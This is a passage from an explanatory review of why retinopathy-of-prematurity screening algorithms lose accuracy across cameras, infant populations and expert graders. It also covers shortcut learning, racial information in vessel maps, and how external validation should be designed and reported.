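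Differences in image shape can also cause problems. Vinekar and Bhende show that the square 3nethra image includes arcs of retina at the top and bottom that the rectangular RetCam image cuts off. If a developer resizes a 640 × 480 image to a square without preserving its proportions, everything in it becomes a third taller relative to its width. A horizontal vessel then looks a third thicker than an identical vertical one, and curves change shape. Developers can avoid this distortion by cropping the sides, which loses retina, or by padding the image, which adds black bands.

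*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) used a network already trained on retinal images to classify photographs of 8,524 Brazilian patients taken with two cameras. Across 12 disease-classification tasks, neither higher input resolution nor a different final classifier consistently reduced the performance gaps between the cameras. The Nikon's images were also more than twice as likely as the Canon's to be of inadequate quality, and higher input resolution cannot restore detail lost to blur. The study covered retinal disease in general rather than ROP, and its cameras were not made for infants.

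### Where the photographer points the camera

The person holding the camera decides which part of the retina the network receives. In Vinekar's programme, doctors, nurses and technicians all take the pictures after 30 to 90 working days of training. They record video to reduce the effect of movement and save still images of the required areas. In Lin and colleagues' smartphone test, a nurse chose the useful frames from a video. A different nurse might have kept different frames, so the nurse's choice is part of what was tested.

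The usual protocol has five views of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and four aimed up, down, toward the nose and toward the temple. Ji and colleagues measured how much of the retina these views covered in SUNDROP, a Stanford screening network that uses 130° RetCams. In images of 73 infants, the largest circle around the disc that the four outer views together covered averaged 144.5°, only 14.5° more than a single central view. Even so, they report that the network had missed no disease needing treatment in more than 1,800 infants.

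A narrower lens makes coverage harder, particularly for i-ROP DL, whose quality check rejects images that don't show the optic disc. By Ji and colleagues' formula, a photographer who keeps the disc at the very edge of each outer view can cover a circle of up to 154° with a 130° camera, but only about 134° with a 100° camera. To match the SUNDROP average, an ICON photographer would have to take some pictures with the disc out of frame.

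When Derks and colleagues ran i-ROP DL on ICON images from Rotterdam, most of the images failed the quality check because they showed only the outer retina without the disc, were too dark or too bright, or were out of focus or blurred by movement. The algorithm had been trained on the five standard views, but the Rotterdam hospital had no fixed protocol and took an average of 10 images per eye at each examination. Derks and colleagues think a protocol that keeps the disc in view would reduce the rejections. Such a protocol would suit a network that grades vessels better than one that detects the ridge, because detecting the ridge requires a view of the outer retina, whether or not the disc is visible.

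### How a network comes to depend on the camera

A network can learn to rely on a feature that stays the same in every training image. If all the images come from one camera, a vessel of a given width in the eye always covers about the same number of pixels, and a filter tuned to that number works well. These images don't teach the network that the scale can change, so its reliance on one scale only becomes apparent with images from another camera.

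A different problem arises when the training images come from several cameras or hospitals and disease is more common in some of them. The network can then use the camera as a clue to the diagnosis, which is called shortcut learning. In an invented example, a developer combines 1,000 images from a referral hospital, 400 of them diseased, with 1,000 from a community programme that uses another camera, 50 of them diseased. A network that distinguished only the cameras, and gave every referral image the same higher score, would give that score to 89% of the diseased images and 39% of the healthy ones. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.89 − 0.39) / 2 = 0.75 without any information about the retina. At a hospital with one camera, every image would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

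This shortcut also affects how developers should test a network trained on two cameras, because it can raise the score if they pool the test images. Chen and colleagues reported their combined model's results separately for the North American and Nepali images. Within each set, recognising the camera would not have helped the model tell diseased images from healthy ones.

Shortcuts of this kind are well documented elsewhere in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites networks that relied on signs of the hospital in chest X-rays and of the scanner's manufacturer in MRI. The clearest evidence of how a network recognises a camera comes from an experiment outside medicine. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) describes networks that were meant to identify manufacturers but learned to recognise the camera, and so did poorly on images where camera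 and label were no longer linked. Networks trained to name the camera from the left halves of images could also do it from the right halves. This largely rules out the noise pattern of individual pixels, which would differ between the halves. Texture left by the camera's sharpening, filtering and compression is a likelier clue. Retinal cameras also process their images, and the PNG and JPEG files from Pune could differ in this kind of texture.

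For retinal photographs, the evidence is less direct. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) presents a method for separating information about the camera from information about the patient, so that a network cannot use one as a substitute for the other. The researchers trained it on 75,989 images of healthy eyes with 14 camera labels. Many images were missing a strip at the top and bottom, so they masked all the images to the same visible area. An infant camera would be just as easy to recognise from the outline of its image, since a complete circle in a square frame suggests a 3nethra and a circle with its top and bottom cut off suggests a RetCam.

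No ROP study seems to have trained a network to identify the camera or hospital. The closest evidence is *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which trained networks to predict whether parents had reported their baby's race as Black or White, using 4,095 RetCam images of 245 infants with normal retinal vessels. The AUPRC per image was 0.999 from colour photographs, which is unsurprising because pigmentation affects the colour of the retina. It was still 0.938 from grey vessel maps. Chance would be 0.39 or 0.61, depending on which group counts as positive.

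The researchers then removed more and more information from the maps by deleting uncertain pixels, setting the rest to the same brightness and thinning every vessel to a line one pixel wide. Prediction got worse but generally stayed above chance. Networks even did well on maps with only the faintest pixel values, which look black to a person. Coyner and colleagues suggest that the vessels themselves may differ between the groups, or that the segmentation network may trace them differently on darker and lighter retinas. If the second explanation is right, a new camera's lighting could also affect how the network traces vessels, but the researchers could not test this because every image came from a RetCam.

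### Is the ridge more fragile than the vessels?

Researchers often suggest that vessel grading should be less affected by a change of camera than stage detection. They argue that a narrower lens may miss the stage lesion and resizing may blur it away, but the central vessels should stay visible in both cases. They add that a segmentation step can remove colour and lighting before the vessels are graded. In an interview for *An Eye on AI in the NICU* (Shaw, 2026), Praveer Singh, who worked on i-ROP DL, called the segmentation step a "likely explanation" for the system's good results in India, Mongolia and Nepal.

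The best support for the first part comes from human readers. Lin and colleagues photographed 71 infants with a RetCam and then with a smartphone attachment, and had ophthalmologists grade the images from 198 eye examinations. The ophthalmologists could judge zone and stage in every RetCam set but in none of the smartphone sets, because the smartphone's view was too narrow. No algorithm could find a ridge that lies outside the picture. The ophthalmologists could still judge plus disease in the 181 smartphone sets that were good enough to grade, and their grades agreed with the bedside examination with a kappa of 0.619. That kappa is uncertain because only seven eyes had plus or pre-plus disease. The photographer also had no free hand to rotate the eye to show more of the outer retina. The study didn't test whether a network would recognise a visible ridge less reliably on a new camera.

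Agrawal and colleagues' results from Pune fit the argument less well. The team used the same type of segmentation network to trace the optic disc, the vessels and the ridge, with separate sets of 50 images for each camera and structure.

| Structure | Dice score, 3nethra | Dice score, RetCam |
|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Vessels | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Ridge | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The ridge was no harder to trace than the vessels on either camera. Segmentation was worse on the RetCam than on the 3nethra, and the gap was somewhat larger for the ridge than for the vessels, but largest for the optic disc, the most conspicuous of the three structures. These figures are weak evidence because each comes from about 10 test images. The RetCam figures are also inconsistent, since the shares of vessel pixels found and missed add up to 86% instead of 100%. And the experiment did not test a trained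 network on an unfamiliar camera. Still, a vessel grader depends on its segmentation step, so poorer segmentation on some images can make its grades less accurate.

The colour part of Singh's explanation is plausible but untested. Removing colour does not change scale, so a vessel that covers more pixels in the photograph also covers more in the map. Coyner and colleagues' results show that the maps retain information that the maps' developers had expected them to remove. Researchers could test Singh's explanation by training one grader on vessel maps and another on the original photographs, with the same infants and labels, and comparing how much accuracy each loses on a second camera.

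No published study appears to have run both stage detection and vessel grading on images of the same infants from two cameras. The closest comparison is between separate tests on 3nethra images from Nepal, where the North American stage network still ranked images well and i-ROP DL also scored highly. But the two tests had different targets. The stage network missed many lesions, largely because of its threshold, and a vessel grader's threshold can also be wrong on a new camera. Tang found that the gap between cameras varied substantially across diagnostic tasks, so it may well differ between the two ROP tasks too. For now, the case that a new camera affects ridge detection more than vessel grading is strongest for cameras with a narrow view, whose photographs may not include the ridge at all.

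## How do infants, disease rates and expert labels differ between places?

Two hospitals that use the same camera can still take very different photographs because they care for different infants. Their doctors may also grade the same eye differently, so the same algorithm output can count as correct at one hospital and wrong at the other.

### Heavier infants with severe disease

Severe ROP mostly affects the smallest babies where neonatal care is advanced, but much heavier babies also develop it elsewhere. *Characteristics of infants with severe retinopathy of prematurity* (Gilbert, Fielder and colleagues, 2005) compared affected infants in countries at different levels of development. The infants' mean birth weights were 737 to 763 g in highly developed countries and 903 to 1,527 g in less developed ones, according to the medical reference site eMedicine.

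More recent figures show the same pattern. *Clinical characteristics and treatment response of treatment requiring retinopathy of prematurity* (Ozdemir, Ozdek and colleagues, 2025) covers 365 infants from 33 Turkish centres who needed treatment despite being born at 32 to 37 weeks and weighing more than 1,500 g. On average they were born at 33 weeks and weighed 1,896 g, and the heaviest weighed 3,760 g. These records show that large babies can be affected, but they leave out Turkey's smaller infants, so the averages don't describe a typical case. In Norway, a registry cohort of 1,156 preterm infants had a mean gestational age of 26.2 weeks and a mean weight of 830 g, and 13.1% developed severe ROP, according to the European review *Most Up-to-Date Analysis of Epidemiological Data on the Screening Guidelines*.

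Much of the difference probably comes from how well nurseries control oxygen. Too much oxygen stops the retinal vessels from growing, and a nursery can control the dose only if it has a blender to mix oxygen with air and a monitor to measure oxygen in the blood. Campbell, Singh and colleagues (2021) compared vascular severity scores across Indian nurseries. Among infants who weighed more than 1,500 g and were born after 31 weeks, the median score was 3.1 in nurseries without this equipment and 2.7 in the others. Two hospitals in the same city can therefore have different patterns of disease, and a hospital's pattern can change when it buys oxygen monitors.

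National screening rules reflect these differences. The Chinese rule in the table comes from *Screening for retinopathy of prematurity in North China*. The Nepali rule comes from AJMC's *Using AI to Screen for Preventable Infant Blindness in Underresourced Countries*, which describes the criteria used in one study.

| Country | Birth weight | or gestational age at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | under 1,200 g | under 30 weeks |
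| United States | 1,500 g or less | 30 weeks or less |
| Turkey (since 2021) | 1,700 g or less | 34 weeks or less |
| Nepal | 1,700 g or less | under 36 weeks |
| China (2014) | under 2,000 g | under 32 weeks |

*Most of these countries also screen some larger infants who have been seriously ill.*

Screening rules determine which infants can appear in a training set. In the American cohort behind i-ROP DL, hospitals routinely screened infants born before 31 weeks or weighing less than 1,501 g, so large infants like those in the Turkish series would rarely have been included. Their disease may also take a different course. Of the 365 Turkish infants, 47% already needed treatment at their first examination, and 16% had aggressive ROP, which develops quickly, involves severe plus disease and may skip the usual stages. A network trained to find a ridge could miss the disease in an eye that never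 formed a typical ridge. A network that grades the blood vessels should do better on such an eye, but neither prediction seems to have been tested in large infants.

Retinal colour also varies. In the RetCam photographs that Coyner and colleagues used to predict race, White infants' images contained more red and Black infants' images more blue. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* argues from photographs of adults that ethnic labels are only a rough guide to this variation. Fewer than a fifth of public retinal image datasets even record characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity.

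### How common and how severe the disease is

Disease rates can differ a lot within one country. *Diagnosis and Risk Factors in Retinopathy of Prematurity* reports that 16.6% of screened infants at one Turkish centre had ROP and none reached stage 3. It cites another Turkish study with a rate of 30%. *Clinicoepidemiological Profile of Retinopathy of Prematurity* gives a range of 20% to 60% across Indian studies.

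This variation depends partly on which infants a hospital screens. At the Turkish centre, 39.2% of infants under 1,500 g had ROP, compared with 13.3% of heavier ones. The overall rate was 16.6%, which implies that only about one in eight screened infants weighed less than 1,500 g. A hospital that screens more widely will find more cases but have a lower rate among the infants it screens.

A lower rate also reduces the positive predictive value. Suppose an algorithm has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity and screens 1,000 infants:

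| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased infants flagged | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Healthy infants flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 190 / 270 = 70% | 19 / 117 = 16% |
| Diseased infants missed | 10 | 1 |

At the second hospital, five out of six referrals would be unnecessary. A specialist there might conclude that the algorithm doesn't work, even though its error rates are the same as at the first hospital.

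This example held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they also change from place to place, because some diseased eyes are easier to recognise than others and the mix varies. Suppose an algorithm catches 99% of infants with severe disease and 80% of those whose disease only just meets the definition. If 80 of every 100 diseased infants are severe cases, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 95%. If only 30 are severe, its sensitivity drops to about 86%, even though it detects each group at the same rate as before.

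Specificity changes for the same reason. When the target is more-than-mild ROP, the negative group includes infants with mild ROP as well as those with none. If an algorithm correctly classifies as negative 97% of infants without ROP but only 70% of those with mild disease, its specificity is about 94% where mild cases make up 10% of the negative group and 86% where they make up 40%. The AUROC changes too, because it is harder to rank a borderline case above a mild one than a severe case above a normal eye.

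Type 2 or pre-plus disease can be harder to detect with the vascular severity score than plus disease. In Taylor and colleagues' data, a threshold just above 2.4 would miss about a quarter of examinations with type 2 or pre-plus disease. Among eyes with plus disease from the same set of examinations, a quarter of scores were 5.8 or lower (Choi, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Variability in Plus Disease Identified Using a Deep Learning-Based Retinopathy of Prematurity*), so the same threshold would miss far fewer of them.

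An accuracy figure from another country is hard to interpret without knowing how many infants had severe, borderline, mild or no disease. If a study reports sensitivity separately for each group, readers can see whether the algorithm did worse on comparable eyes or was tested on more difficult ones.

### Where experts draw the line

Experts also disagree about which eyes are diseased. Under the 2021 international classification, doctors judge plus disease from the vessels throughout zone I rather than by counting affected quadrants of the retina. The classification also replaced the term "aggressive posterior ROP" with "aggressive ROP", because this form can occur outside the back of the eye and in larger infants, especially where resources are limited. Labels from before and after 2021 may therefore differ slightly in meaning even when the wording is the same.

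The classification did not set a numerical cutoff for plus disease. In *P Score*, Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024) used nine reference photographs of increasing severity to try to make grading more consistent. Thirty ophthalmologists graded 150 photographs twice, once as no plus, pre-plus or plus, and once by choosing the closest reference photograph (the P score). Agreement between them was 0.67 with the three categories and 0.75 with the nine photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The higher agreement suggests some disagreement comes from forcing a continuous change into three categories. Binenbaum and colleagues do not yet recommend using the P score instead of a plus diagnosis to decide on treatment.

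Expert agreement varies by feature. *Evaluating the Feasibility of a Telescreening Program for Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a Danish test of remote screening, compared an off-site ophthalmologist's grades with those of three on-site colleagues and found a weighted kappa of 0.69 for both stage and plus disease but 0.37 for zone. A disagreement about zone alone can change an infant's diagnosis. For example, stage 3 disease without plus is type 1 ROP in zone I but type 2 in zone II.

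Systematic differences in grading between countries matter more for external tests than random disagreement between individual graders. Fleck, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, looked for such a difference after oxygen trials in which British doctors treated 19.2% of infants for ROP, Australian doctors 7.7% and New Zealand doctors 7.5%. The infants were similar across the three countries, received similar oxygen and died at similar rates, and all the doctors had instructions to treat type 1 ROP.

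Seven British ophthalmologists and 11 from Australia and New Zealand graded the same RetCam images from 42 eye examinations. On average, the British group diagnosed plus disease in 14.1 examinations and recommended treatment in 13.9, compared with 8.5 and 9.4 for the other group. Six examinations appeared twice, and most doctors gave them nearly the same grades both times, so the disagreements came largely from different thresholds for diagnosis and treatment rather than careless grading.

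This difference in grading probably explains part of the treatment gap. The British group recommended treatment about one and a half times as often, but the actual treatment rate was two and a half times as high. These ratios are not directly comparable because Fleck and colleagues selected the images to cover a range of severity, and two thirds of the infants had received treatment at some point. The trials did not show which threshold was better for the infants. At age two, 3.2% of the children in Britain had severe visual impairment, against 0.55% in Australia, but in the British subgroup with recorded causes, most cases were due to problems in the brain rather than the retina.

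Grottenberg and colleagues found in *Stable incidence but regional differences in retinopathy of prematurity in Norway* that the odds of severe ROP at one institution were 5.36 times those at the largest one (confidence interval 3.05 to 9.43). Austeng and colleagues (2026) then tested whether differences in grading could explain why one region treated more infants. All 15 Norwegian ophthalmologists who make treatment decisions for ROP graded 180 American photographs (The Ophthalmologist, *ROP Variability Across Norway*, 2026). Doctors at the centre serving the region with the most treatment tended to diagnose plus disease less often than both the Norwegian and the American reference standards.

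The regional difference remains unexplained, but Austeng told Norwegian SciTech News that it could come from differences in survival, infections or lung disease that requires oxygen. The test covered only plus disease, and the doctors knew about the regional differences before they took part, so some may have graded more cautiously than usual. Still, the results from Britain and Norway show that a high treatment rate does not reliably indicate how readily local doctors diagnose plus disease.

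Labels can also change over time. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Agreement on ROP Severity Poor* summarises a Danish study that attributed part of a rise in treatment between 1997 and 2006 to doctors treating earlier disease. In Modern Retina, J. Peter Campbell pointed out that clinicians' diagnoses of plus disease from images also change when they know the infant's gestational age, although it should make no difference. Where affected infants are larger, a doctor who has seen the chart may be less inclined to diagnose plus disease than one who has seen only the photograph.

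### How graders can make an algorithm look worse

The British and Australasian averages can show how much this matters. Suppose an algorithm flags as many of the 42 examinations as the average British grader. If both groups rank the eyes in the same order and differ only in their cutoffs, the British graders diagnose plus disease in every eye where the Australasian graders do.

| Algorithm matches | Labels come from | Sensitivity | Specificity |
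|---|---|---|---|
| British graders | British graders | 100% | 100% |
| British graders | Australasian graders | 100% | 27.9 / 33.5 = 83% |
| Australasian graders | British graders | 8.5 / 14.1 = 60% | 100% |

An algorithm that learned the Australasian cutoff perfectly would appear to miss 40% of plus disease in Britain, even with the same camera and infants. Its AUROC would still be 1, because the ranking of the eyes would be the same.

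A misplaced threshold produces the same pattern, so test results alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The North American stage network could have appeared to miss half of the Nepali lesions because the graders of the Nepali images counted fainter lines as stage 1 than the graders of the North American images did. Having one group of experts grade a sample of images from both places would show whether the original graders used different standards.

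Random labelling errors cause a different problem, which gets worse where disease is rare. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of diseased infants and wrongly labels 5% of healthy ones as diseased, and these labels are used to test an algorithm that makes no errors. If 200 of 1,000 infants have the disease, the grader labels 180 of them and 40 healthy infants as diseased. The algorithm flags only 180 of these 220, so its apparent sensitivity is 82%. If only 20 infants have the disease, the grader labels 18 of them and 49 healthy infants as diseased, and the algorithm's apparent sensitivity falls to 27% (18 of 67).

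These error rates are invented, and combining several experts' readings should reduce errors. But the example shows why grading that is accurate enough for a referral hospital may be misleading in a screening programme where most infants are healthy.

Researchers sometimes use a network to check examiners' diagnoses. Choi and colleagues used one to score 168 eyes that 11 examiners had diagnosed with plus disease, and the vascular severity scores ranged from 1.1 to 9.0. One examiner routinely diagnosed plus disease in milder eyes than the others did. The lowest scores may be the algorithm's errors rather than the examiners', because the algorithm had only a photograph, while the examiners had looked at the infants directly.

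### Can removing colour remove bias?

Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested whether vessel maps remove the risk of racial bias by trying to predict race from them. Their paper, *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, is the journal version of *Not Color Blind*.

The 94 Black and 151 White infants all had normal retinal vessels and had never been treated for ROP, so a classifier could not use differences in disease or treatment to tell the two groups apart. None had siblings in the data. The test set had 1,350 images of 70 infants who were not in the training set.

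| Input to the network | AUPRC per image | AUPRC per infant |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Grey vessel map | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| Vessels thinned to one-pixel lines | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| Thinned, using only pixels at least 78% likely to be vessel | 0.705 | 0.902 |
| Thinned, using only pixels at least 98% likely to be vessel | 0.397 | 0.394 |

*Chance is about 0.39.*

The results per infant are better because they combine about 19 images of each infant. Prediction fell to chance only when the maps had almost no vessels left, and such maps would also be useless for diagnosing ROP.

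Coyner and colleagues think the network that draws the maps is the most likely cause. White infants made up 93% of its training set, and it seems to trace more of the large vessels in their eyes than in Black infants' eyes. But it was trained on grey photographs with adjusted contrast, so the researchers could not fully explain how pigmentation would affect it. They also cite a study that found wider retinal vessels in Black participants than in White participants, after adjusting for age and sex. Width cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one-pixel lines still revealed race.

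These results show that removing colour does not remove all information about race. They do not show that i-ROP DL diagnoses ROP less accurately in Black infants, since every infant in the experiment had normal vessels and no network was used to detect disease. Bias could arise if disease were more common in one group in the training data, because a network could then use race as a shortcut to the diagnosis. It could also arise if the maps showed less of the vessels in dark retinas, because a grader could then underestimate the severity of disease. Comparing the scores of Black and White infants with the same expert grade could test the second possibility.

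Direct measurements of accuracy by race or sex are hard to find. *Fairness and generalisability in deep learning of retinopathy of prematurity screening algorithms* (Nakayama, Mitchell and Ribeiro, 2023) reviewed ROP algorithms, covering 180,228 images, and found that only two articles described the infants' sex and none applied any control for bias. Good accuracy in several countries is encouraging, but overall accuracy can hide lower accuracy in a small group.

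Measuring such a weakness takes many infants. Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity for disease that needs treatment is 95% in one group and 85% in another. A study would need about 140 affected infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 7 or 8 in every 100 screened infants needed treatment, as in the Canadian figures, the study would have to screen nearly 1,900 infants per group. The whole American programme in *Multinational External Validation of Autonomous Retinopathy of Prematurity Screening* (Coyner, Murickan and colleagues, 2024) had 1,545 infants.

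## How should generalisation be tested?

A new hospital can bring a different camera, different infants and different graders at once, and a single accuracy figure mixes their effects. To learn anything more specific, testers have to decide before they run the algorithm which of these should change, which infants to include and how to count the results.

### Preparing the algorithm

Testers first need infants whose images were not used in training, so the data have to be split by infant rather than by image, as they were for i-ROP DL. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of medical prediction models, defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data.

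A random split can put recordings of the same infant in both the training and test sets. Ortiz, Patiño and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Screening for Retinopathy of Prematurity in Low-Resource Settings*, trained a network on smartphone videos from Mexico and Argentina. They split both the videos and the single frames by stratified random sampling, and they describe no step that kept each infant's recordings together. With 524 videos of 512 infants, a split by video could put at most 12 infants in both sets, but a split by frame could put many more in both, because each video yields many frames.

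Testers then hold fixed everything that turns an image into a decision: the network, the quality check, the threshold and the rule for combining several images. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as applying a model as originally specified, without refitting it. When Derks and colleagues tested i-ROP DL on ICON images, they set the threshold at a vascular severity score of 2.9 because the developers were seeking commercial approval for that value on the RetCam. Earlier tests had used 3.0 and 3.1.

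The rule for combining results from several images into one result per infant can matter as much as the threshold. Derks and colleagues averaged the scores of each eye's readable images and used the higher of the two eyes' averages. Ortiz and colleagues counted an infant as positive if any one of up to three frames was positive. In their study, sensitivity rose from 76.7% per frame to 93.3% per infant, while specificity fell from 64.3% to 55.2%. Testers who choose the rule after seeing the results can pick the one that gives better figures.

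### Choosing the infants and the diagnosis

The safest sample is every infant the programme screened over a set period. Testers who pick infants by hand tend to end up with sharp images and obvious disease. Riley and colleagues note that most external validations use whatever data were available, which may not represent the setting where the model will be used.

Some studies include extra diseased infants to measure sensitivity more precisely. Ying, Maguire and colleagues did this with 100 infants from e-ROP, a telemedicine study, in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (2020). In their sample, 29% had disease that warranted referral, compared with 19.4% in the full study. They warn against calculating predictive values directly from such a sample. Even within e-ROP, the proportion with such disease ranged from 8.8% to 29.7% between nurseries,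 so each nursery would need its own predictive value.

The reference standard has to come from someone who does not know the algorithm's output, and ideally from more than the photographs the algorithm receives. In e-ROP, an ophthalmologist examined each infant, and separate readers graded the photographs without knowing the examination result. If the diagnosis comes from the photographs alone, a lesion outside the frame counts as absent, and an algorithm that misses the disease is scored as correct. Ortiz and colleagues took their reference diagnosis from three ophthalmologists who had watched the full videos, so a lesion that was not visible in the video could not be scored as an error by the network.

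Derks and colleagues took their initial labels from bedside examinations. Three graders then reassessed only the 105 of 359 eye examinations in which the ophthalmologist had noted abnormal central vessels. This makes the positive labels more reliable, but any pre-plus disease the ophthalmologist missed is still labelled healthy. If the algorithm detects it, the detection counts as a false positive.

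### Counting unreadable images

An algorithm can output "disease", "no disease" or "unreadable", but sensitivity and specificity are defined for only two outputs. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 infants have disease. The quality check rejects images from 20 diseased and 80 healthy infants as unreadable. Of the rest, the algorithm correctly classifies 76 of 80 diseased infants and 738 of 820 healthy ones.

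| Treatment of unreadable infants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 76 / 80 = 95% | 738 / 820 = 90% |
| Refer them to a specialist | 96 / 100 = 96% | 738 / 900 = 82% |
| Treat them as negative | 76 / 100 = 76% | 818 / 900 = 91% |

Referring infants whose images are unreadable is usually the safest policy, so a test should normally count them as referred. But this also favours algorithms with strict image-quality checks. An algorithm that rejected every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and save specialists no work. Testers should therefore report how many infants had unreadable images, and how many of those infants had disease, alongside the accuracy figures.

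Derks and colleagues referred any examination without a readable image of both eyes. This applied to 51 of 213 examinations, including some in which the ophthalmologist had examined only one eye. Four of the 51 showed type 1 ROP and counted as detected whatever the score. Ortiz and colleagues instead dropped any frame that none of the three experts could judge. Dropping these frames makes the comparison with the experts cleaner but removes some of the hardest images from the test.

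### What each kind of test can show

*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) distinguishes internal validation, which uses the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses new patients from another place or time. Dividing these categories further is helpful for an ROP algorithm. The table lists the resulting types of validation, roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence of how the algorithm will perform elsewhere.

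| Test | What differs from training | What a good result supports | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split by infant | Only the individual infants | The network did more than memorise its training images | Performance anywhere else |
| Later period, same hospital | Staff, care and sometimes equipment | The algorithm copes with recent changes there | Other hospitals |
| New hospital, same camera model | Operators, infants and graders | It does not depend on one hospital's habits | Other cameras |
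| New camera, same programme | Lens, light, sensor and processing | It works with that camera on those infants | Other populations |
| New country | Infants, graders, operators and often the camera | It works in that setting as a whole | The cause of any loss |
| Prospective use | The whole process, including retakes and staff decisions | It works as part of that programme | Other programmes |

The order is not strict. Data from a new hospital across town may differ less from the training data than data collected at the original hospital ten years later. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a range from reproducibility, where the new data resemble the training data, to transportability, where they differ. Readers can interpret a test better if they know how different the two sets of infants and images were.

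Collins and colleagues are particularly critical of random splits. They object to calling the two halves independent, since both come from the same source, and warn that researchers can keep splitting until they like the result. With data from several hospitals, they prefer internal-external cross-validation, in which developers train on all the hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. The developers then train the final model on all the data, and the separate results show how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

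Collins and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients. Its AUROC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across nine regions of the United Kingdom. The nine institutions behind the North American stage network could have supported a similar analysis, but it would have meant training the network nine more times. Collins and colleagues accept a single split by location when a large dataset makes repeated training impractical.

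Prospective tests can give worse results than tests on stored images. In the review by Nikolaidou and colleagues, a Chinese network called DeepROP had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 99% on its test set, but 85% and 97% in a clinical setting. Stored images can also make a system look worse than it would be in use. Ortiz and colleagues' software found good frames in 376 of 456 test videos (82.5%). In a clinic, if the software found no good frames, the operator could record another video while the baby's pupils were still dilated.

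Several good external results make success at the next hospital more likely but don't guarantee it. Published results as a group are also probably too favourable. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish external tests in which their own model does badly, and that journals have little interest in external tests of any kind.

### Separating the camera from the infants

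To find out why accuracy fell in a new country, testers need to vary the camera and the population separately. With two of each, there are four combinations. The sensitivities here are invented:

| | Original camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original population | 95% | 93% |
| New population | 92% | 80% |

Most studies fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because a hospital usually owns one kind of camera and testers use the pictures it already has. Here, they would see a fall from 95% to 80% but could not tell how much of the 15-point drop was due to the camera and how much to the population. If they also tested the original camera in the new population, they could attribute 3 points to the population and 12 to the camera.

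The fourth cell shows whether the camera has the same effect in both populations. In this example, the new camera lowers performance by 12 points in the new population but by only 2 in the original one. That could happen if the new camera's light were too weak for dark retinas but adequate for pale ones. A hospital serving the original population could then switch cameras with little loss of performance, which the other three cells would not have shown.

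Real tests often change the camera and the population together. Derks and colleagues cite sensitivities for type 1 ROP of 100% on American RetCam images and 97.3% on Indian 3nethra images, both at a threshold of 3.1. The small gap is reassuring about the combined change, but a loss in sensitivity from the new camera could have been offset by a gain from infants with more obvious disease. Their own test also changed both, from RetCams in North America to an ICON in Rotterdam.

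A screening programme that uses two cameras can test a classifier on both within one country. Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence based screening tool*, drew on an Indian programme that photographed 5,944 infants with RetCam and Forus cameras between 2011 and 2022. Comparing accuracy on the two cameras within such a programme removes differences between countries, but the infants could still differ if some districts had only one of the cameras or if one camera was introduced later. Research on diabetic retinopathy offers a model for reporting this comparison. Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, calculated sensitivity, specificity and the share of gradable images separately for three cameras.

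The best way to isolate the camera's effect is to photograph the same infants with both cameras at the same visit, so that the eyes, the disease and the reference diagnosis are identical. The pilot study of the 3nethra in India and the smartphone test with 71 infants both did this with human readers, but an algorithm could also read such pairs. The cameras should be used in random order, because a baby may be more restless, or the pupils smaller, during the second session.

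Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an algorithm detects disease in 95 of 100 diseased infants on one camera and 90 of 100 on another. If each camera photographed a different group of infants, the 95% margin of error around the 5-point difference would be about 7.3 points. It would be about 5.1 points if both cameras photographed the same 100 infants and the algorithm's results differed between cameras for only seven of them.

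The scores themselves are even more informative. If every infant's vascular severity score is half a point lower on the new camera, a few dozen pairs of images may be enough to show it, and most can come from healthy infants. Some infants with the disease are still needed to check that their scores shift by the same amount. The main drawback is that each infant has to be photographed a second time.

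### How much does a perfect score prove?

Papers on ROP algorithms often report that the algorithm caught every infant who needed treatment. How reassuring that is depends on how many such infants there were. If the true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of catching all *n* independent cases is *s* to the power *n*. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval has as its lower bound the value of *s* at which a perfect run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

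lower bound = 0.025^(1/*n*)

| Cases, all caught | Lower bound for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 72 | 95% |
| 100 | 96% |

An algorithm that caught all 20 cases in a test could therefore still miss one case in six. To rule out a sensitivity below 95%, testers need 72 cases with no misses, or 110 with one. Finding 72 cases would require screening roughly 1,000 infants if 7 or 8 in every 100 need treatment, as in the Canadian figures, or 3,600 if only 2 in 100 do.

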